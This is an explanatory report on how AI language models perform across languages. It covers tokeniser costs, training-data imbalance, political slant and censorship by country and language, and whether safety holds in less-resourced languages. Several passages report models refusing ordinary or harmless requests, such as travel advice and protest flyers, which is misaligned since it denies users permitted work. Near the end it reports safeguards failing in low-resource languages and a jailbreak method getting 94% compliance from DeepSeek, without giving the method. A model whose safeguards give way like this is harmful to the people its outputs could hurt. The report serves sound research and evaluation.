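Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The table compares each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers, using figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
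| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

The archive has about twenty times as many pages per German speaker as per Arabic speaker. English's share of the archive had fallen to 40.6% by July 2026, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), but Arabic's was still about 0.7%.

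The web may be less English than Common Crawl's archive of it. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese, and Common Crawl concedes that its data have always been biased towards English. The text a developer collects for training can be even more English than the archive. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 774 training runs, notes that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 came from text in languages other than English.

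Many languages have almost no text to train on. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, sorted 101 languages by the amount of text in Common Crawl. Seven had more than 100 billion tokens each, while 36 had ten million or fewer, which is less than 80 novels' worth, though a few of those 36, such as Hittite, are long dead. A developer can train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. Longpre and colleagues saw these diminishing returns even in Hindi and Swahili.

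### How a tokeniser cuts up text

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample. It joins that pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until it has perhaps 200,000 tokens. In English, "t" and "h" soon join, then "th" and "e", and most common words end up as single tokens.

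If a language is rare in the sample, few of its letter combinations are frequent enough for the tokeniser to join, so its words stay in fragments. The script matters too. An English letter is one byte, but a Hindi, Khmer or Amharic character is three, so an unfamiliar word can take three tokens per character. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser uses an average of 2.4 tokens per word for Bambara, a West African language, in Latin letters and 10.9 in the N'Ko script.

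A language written in Latin letters can still have a high token count. Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with tone marks, had the highest token count relative to English of any language that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) tested on GPT-4o's tokeniser.

Part of the gap between languages comes from a design fault in some tokenisers. A tokeniser usually splits text into words by a fixed rule before it joins smaller pieces into tokens, and some rules don't treat vowel signs as letters. In Hindi, many vowels are written as signs added to a consonant, so such a rule splits words in the middle, and the tokeniser can't rejoin the parts. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) warns that developers may mistake this fault for a shortage of data and spend money on more text, which can't fix it.

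### What the extra tokens cost

The English sentence "The clinic is closed tomorrow, so please come on Monday." has ten words and two punctuation marks, and takes about 12 tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured how many tokens the same news articles need in different languages. The table applies the paper's average ratios for OpenAI's GPT-5 family tokeniser to this sentence and to some larger jobs.

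| | English | French | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens relative to English | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Tokens in the sentence | 12 | 16 | 19 | 39 |
| Price of a job that costs $100 in English | $100 | $136 | $161 | $324 |
| Time for an answer that takes 10 seconds in English | 10 s | 14 s | 16 s | 32 s |
| Text that fits in 128,000 tokens, in English-equivalent tokens | 128,000 | 94,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

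If the provider charges the same per token in every language and the model writes tokens at a constant speed, a Khmer user waits three times as long and pays three times as much for the same answer. The user can also give the model less than a third as much text.

Long conversations can widen the gap, because a program often sends the whole history again with each new message. Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, once a request passed 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation reached that point at the 29th message and an English one at the 41st. Between those points, each French message cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. Serval assumed the provider gave no discount for text it had already processed. Many providers offer one, so the real difference would often be smaller.

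Hindi text needs 1.34 times as many tokens as the same text in English on the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3, 2.90 times as many on DeepSeek's and 4.56 times as many on Alibaba's Qwen3 tokeniser. Tokenisers handle their developers' home languages more efficiently. DeepSeek's needs 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English, whereas the tokeniser from Mistral, a French company, needs 40% more. Mistral's has the lowest ratio of French to English tokens of the seven tokenisers that Serval compared.

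These ratios compare languages within one model. Token counts also differ between companies, even for English. Recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, split Serval's English articles into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenisers produced 52,000 to 54,000. Claude is therefore more expensive relative to its rivals than the prices per token suggest.

It is unclear whether extra tokens make answers worse. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's exam results in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). GPT-4o scored 37% in Wolof, which needs few tokens, and 59% in Amharic, which needs many. But with only 15 languages, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to stand out from chance. Somide also counts tokens per word, which overstates how many tokens are needed for languages such as Zulu that often put a whole phrase into one word. Serval cites another study, of 16 African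 languages, in which a higher token count predicted lower accuracy.

### How skills carry over from English

Training a model in one language can improve its performance in another. This is why models do much better at arithmetic in Swahili than they would if they had to learn arithmetic separately in each language.

Longpre and colleagues measured this in models with two billion parameters, training them on two languages in equal parts. They asked how much text a mixed model needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone. If the partner language neither helped nor hurt, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the pair would score zero. If it needed only 63 billion, the score would be

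(84 − 63) ÷ 42 = +0.5.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that share a script scored higher on average (−0.23) than pairs that don't (−0.39). Both averages are negative, so in models this small the typical partner language did some harm, probably because the two languages had to share limited capacity.

Larger models have more capacity to share among languages. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can maintain quality in each one with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. The developer then needs only about 69% as much text per language (2.74 ÷ 4), because some of what the model learns from one language carries over to others.

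In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and tracked its "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a concept of largeness. Features specific to each language then turned this concept into a word.

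To check that these features mattered, the researchers replaced the ones for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in French or Chinese as well. The replacement features needed six times their normal strength, according to the full paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared route exists, but weaker evidence about how much the model normally depends on it.

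In Claude 3.5 Haiku, translations of the same paragraph activated many of the same features in the middle layers, but far fewer in the first and last layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice that in a smaller model. The shared concepts still led more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in nine languages and found a similar pattern, with units for concepts in the early and middle layers and many units for particular languages near the end. Models share only part of their grammar processing across languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced how models match verbs to subjects in 29 languages and found that models reuse the same circuits most readily when two languages mark agreement in the same way.

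Transfer may explain how a model can pass a translated physics exam in a language it writes badly. It can do the physics with concepts shared across languages, but it needs text in that language to learn to turn words into concepts and back. This is partly a guess for the smallest languages, since the experiments on opposites used only widely written ones. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

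### What later training does to grammar

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Most of the examples for this stage are in a few widely used languages. Chen and Jumelet tested whether this further training damages a model's grammar in other languages.

They used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and Jumelet ran the test on six families of open-weight models, before and after the later training, and measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

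loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 50%)

With Google's Gemma 3 27B, accuracy in Hebrew fell from 92.2% to 84.3%, a loss of about 19% of its accuracy above 50% (7.9 ÷ 42.2). Accuracy in English fell three points from 99.2%, a loss of about 6% on the same measure. The next table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family and the loss calculated from those averages.

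| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Before | After | Points lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

Later training reduced the models' grammar scores by the largest share in the languages with the least text, but by the fewest percentage points, because their scores started so low. The gap between the top and bottom groups of languages was about 32 points both before and after later training, so most of it must come from the first stage of training.

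There is still good evidence that later training damages models' grammar more easily in these languages. Chen and Jumelet compared sentence pairs on which a model had been equally confident before that training. In every family, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom group as in the top group.

Models may still have some of the grammar they appear to lose in later training. They were given each sentence in a chat format after that training but as plain text before it, so the format could account for part of the drop. When Chen and Jumelet added a short statement in the language being tested, such as "This is a sentence in German", before the test sentence, accuracy recovered by about two points on average, and by more in languages with little text.

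The damage also varies widely between developers. Cohere's TinyAya, a small model designed for many languages, lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, while Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9%. A loss that large is evidently avoidable, but the developers haven't published enough about their methods to show how. The test covers only subject-verb agreement, a small part of grammar.

### Which remedies work?

In the table above, accuracy rises with the amount of text, which suggests that more text would help. Collecting it is slow. Common Crawl has asked volunteers for addresses of pages in languages other than English, and Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people had supplied just over 4,700. Developers also need labelled examples for later training and for tests. Persian has more pages in the archive than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that it lacks these examples.

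A team with a limited budget should usually start from an existing multilingual model, as Singapore's team does. Longpre and colleagues found that training a new model for one language gave better results than this only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Chen and Jumelet counted only seven languages with at least 100 billion tokens.

Developers can also make training text by translating English text or having a model write new text in the language. But the translating model must already know the language well, so this helps least with the languages that have the least text. Even the best model in the round-trip tests lost the meaning of most texts on the chain that included Quechua and Guarani, so training text made this way would contain many errors. Text translated from English also contains few facts about the places where the language is spoken.

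Better tokenisers have produced the clearest gains, though in cost rather than accuracy. An Amharic word took 9.7 times as many tokens as an English one with Llama 3.1, but 3.1 times as many with Llama 4. Meta used a larger vocabulary and ten times as much multilingual text for Llama 4. N'Ko hardly benefited and still takes almost nine times as many tokens as English.

Fairly little text in a language can be enough to improve how a tokeniser handles it. Serval built small English-French tokenisers and found that raising the French share of the sample from nothing to a quarter cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three-quarters reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%. Vocabulary space is limited, so another tokeniser that Serval designed for French needed 30% more tokens for Spanish than Mistral's did. Replacing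 a tokeniser also means retraining at least part of the model, so users usually have to wait for the next model.

Translating the question into English first used to help, but it mostly no longer helps the best models. In the Kazakh and Mongolian tests, it helped the Chinese models but not the American ones. Translation also saves no tokens if the same model does it, since the model still has to process the original question. Translating first is probably still worth trying with small models.

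Scale has helped most in languages with a moderate amount of text. After initial training alone, TinyAya, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 74% on grammar in languages with 10 million to 1 billion tokens of text, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 88%. In languages with less text, TinyAya scored 62% and Gemma 4 only 69%, which is closer to guessing than to the 99% Gemma 4 scored in the languages with the most text. The two models differ in more than size, and Chen and Jumelet tested none of the largest hosted models, which may do better.

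## Do a model's answers depend on its country of origin or the language of the question?

A model's answers depend on both its country of origin and the language of the question. Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and they side with China more often. Models from all over the world also tend to favour China more when asked in Chinese. On political subjects with little connection to China, the choice of model matters much less than the language, and the wording of the request matters most. Models refuse dangerous requests most reliably in English.

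### Telling the two effects apart

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about Taiwan in English and DeepSeek the same question in Chinese, and gets different answers. The developer's country or the language could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers have to ask several models from each country the same questions in both languages.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on seven disputes between the United States and China, and they later repeated the work with newer models. Each model had to agree or disagree with statements such as that an American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. Scores run from −2 (fully pro-Chinese) to +2 (fully pro-American). The researchers also tested the reverse of each statement, so a model that agreed with everything would average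 zero.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese models | −0.22 | −1.27 |
| Five American models | +0.47 | −0.23 |

American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese differ by 1.74 points, but that gap reflects both country and language. When both groups are asked in the same language, the gap shrinks to 0.69 points in English and 1.04 in Chinese. Chinese models asked in English scored almost exactly the same as American models asked in Chinese.

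Asking in Chinese moved all 11 models, including one from Mistral, towards China, by an average of 0.84 points. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the shift is specific to Chinese.

The gap between the two countries' models was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 1.18 on Xinjiang, but only 0.14 on China's alternatives to the dollar, where both groups took China's side. A score of zero isn't necessarily correct. For example, a model gets a pro-Chinese score for saying that American tariffs disrupt trade more than they protect economic security, which many American economists would also say. A score near zero can mean that a model avoided the question. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite averaged −1.38 in Chinese but −0.06 in English, apparently because it rarely took a side in English.

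The spread among models from the same country is about as large as the gap between the two countries' averages. The Chinese models ranged from −1.19 (DeepSeek) to −0.35 (Zhipu's GLM), and the American ones from −0.28 (Gemini) to +0.52 (GPT-4o-mini). Both ranges are about 0.8 points wide, and the gap between the averages is 0.87.

### What Chinese models refuse and repeat

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, mostly from 2023. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused to answer at most 2.8% of the time. Of the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models refused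 more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

Most of these questions are unusually sensitive, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. On the 30 least sensitive questions, the two groups' refusal rates were much closer, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just more cautious about everything. But models can also refuse questions that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

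False answers are harder to notice than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within that range at about 8%.

CAISI, a US government institute, measures how many Chinese Communist Party talking points a model's answers match. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while American models matched 2% to 3%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used more questions for Kimi, so its scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's,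 but testing Kimi only in English would have missed most of the problem.

CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI, and in its announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Even in Chinese, neither model's answers matched most of the talking points. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

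*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 newer models complied with requests involving harmless claims and with requests involving criticism of China from mainstream Western reporting. For ten models, the compliance rate was less than ten percentage points lower for the criticism. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the criticism (83%) than with the harmless claims (70%). Low compliance by Chinese models can look like caution about propaganda when it is partly censorship.

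### Slant in American and European models

American models also tend to give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. If language made no difference, the Chinese-language answer would be more favourable to China's leaders and institutions about half the time. According to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), it was more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

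The effect extends beyond China. In a test covering 37 countries, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often. This shows that they have memorised more of the text, but it doesn't show that their answers are more slanted.

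Another study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), varied which country the requests were about. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models, nearly all American, for material criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about freer countries, even though the board sent the requests from Australia.

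Differences between American models were larger than that 20-point gap. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) found that models' judgements of political figures varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt. They also found differences between models from the same country. American models differed significantly on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international users.

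*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted refusals to answer questions about political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, but most models did not refuse most often in their developer's language. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. The count included answers claiming not to know the person, so some of these refusals may reflect only a lack of knowledge.

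The best evidence of a European slant comes from one small model. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Mistral 7B favoured France when asked in French and disfavoured it when asked in English. But when asked in English, it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, so its English score is a poor guide to its preference.

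### Subjects other than China

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries on 14 subjects, such as gender, climate change and AI regulation. Each model wrote passages for, against and neutral on each subject in 16 languages, and the study measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The table shows how much of the variation in those positions each factor explains, calculated from the paper's results.

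| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 88% |
| Language, including its different effects by subject | 7.4% |
| Subject | 3.1% |
| Choice of model | 1.4% |

Language affected the answers about five times as much as the choice of model, but rephrasing the request had a far larger effect than either. No language consistently produced more conservative answers than another. The differences between languages were fairly similar in all 11 models, which could partly be because every model received the same translations.

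These results don't contradict the larger differences between countries' models on Taiwan or Xinjiang, because Chinese developers have less reason to control what their models write about renewable energy. The method also compares each model's neutral passages with the passages the same model wrote for each side, so it would miss a slant that affected all three kinds of passage equally.

Language also affects which historical figures a model mentions. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The models named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the radio in 85% of answers in Russian, but in only about half of the answers in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who used movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. They named Alexander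 Graham Bell nearly every time in every language, so asking in English made almost no difference. Only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact without naming a rival, so language usually changed which claimants the models named, not whether they acknowledged a dispute.

Some studies find little sign that a model's answers depend on its country of origin or the language of the question. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between answers to English prompts and answers to their Russian, French and Chinese translations. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to a values survey with those of Chinese and American people, and concluded that American values persist in Chinese models. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested models on more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that DeepSeek made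 fairly hawkish choices, similar to those of Google's Gemini and a small Llama model as well as Alibaba's Qwen2. So a Chinese model can defend Beijing's position on Taiwan and still give quite American answers about family life.

### Where the slant comes from

Chinese law is the most obvious cause of refusals. Rules from 2023 require developers to register public AI services and uphold "core socialist values". By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study. This fits the legal explanation but doesn't prove it, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

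Training text is another cause. Waight and colleagues found more than three million Chinese-language documents with state-media content in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. To test the effect of such content, they trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The altered model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

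Bladon and Bent instead blame the later training that teaches a model to chat. They compared seven small open-weight models before and after this stage. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral towards China before it. Afterwards its score was +2.91 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of

e^2.91 ≈ 18 to 1

in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country, including all three Western ones, which moved against China. If the direction were random, a result at least this lopsided would happen one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese.

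The Chinese text that models learned from probably explains the effect of language better than later training does, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to praise Beijing in Chinese. Later training is probably the better explanation for differences between developers whose models were trained on much of the same web text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their questions may miss preferences that models already have before later training.

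A hosted service can also add a filter outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek's API returning an error message about risky content instead of an answer. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot tell users to change the subject and then erase the conversation. Running the weights on another company's servers removes these filters, but any censorship trained into the weights remains. *R1dacted* (2025) examines the censorship that remains when people run DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines.

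### What further training can change

Anyone who has the weights can try to train the censorship out. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

A model distilled from a censored one may not inherit the censorship, even if no one tries to remove it. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they had existed (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

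This weakens one argument for banning Chinese weights, but CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over. It had designed the new model for financial work, and answers on that subject may have contained little political slant to copy. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says those don't use Chinese models.

Further training can add a political slant as well as remove one. The Llama experiment needed only a few thousand articles, and a company that downloads a modified model may not know what someone has added. The developer's country is therefore a weaker guide to the slant of a modified model than to that of the original.

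Albergotti points out that if people can easily remove censorship from a model, they can also remove other restrictions, which would include safeguards against dangerous requests. CTGT did not test this. A hosted service can still check requests and answers from outside the model, but someone with a private copy can leave those checks out.

### Do safeguards work in every language?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons and to respond carefully to someone who may be in danger. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that these protections can weaken in other languages, particularly those with little text, and when a user mixes languages.

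*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The Forum cites this work in its warning. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for LLM evaluations across global languages*, the test was mainly meant to improve testing methods, so it is not a ranking of current models.

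A much broader study comes from Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so benefits if developers worry about this. It tested ten leading models in 79 languages on subjects including hate, violence, misinformation and suicide. Safety was strongest in English and deteriorated across the models in languages with little text, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*. The study used 210,000 combinations of model and prompt, or about

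210,000 ÷ (10 × 79) ≈ 266

prompts per model in each language. That is enough to detect a large drop in one language, but not small differences within each of several subjects.

If a model can barely write Oromo, its instructions for a crime may be too confused to use, even if it fails to refuse. But confused advice makes things worse for someone who is thinking about suicide. They need the model to recognise an indirect cry for help, answer kindly and suggest a service that exists in their country. A model could refuse every request for information about suicide methods and still do all of this badly, so refusal rates are a poor measure of how well it protects vulnerable users.

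Models from different developers can also differ greatly in safety, even when tested in the same language. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That 86-point gap is larger than most of the political differences between Chinese and American models. But the tests compared one Chinese developer with a few American models, so they don't establish a general difference between the countries.
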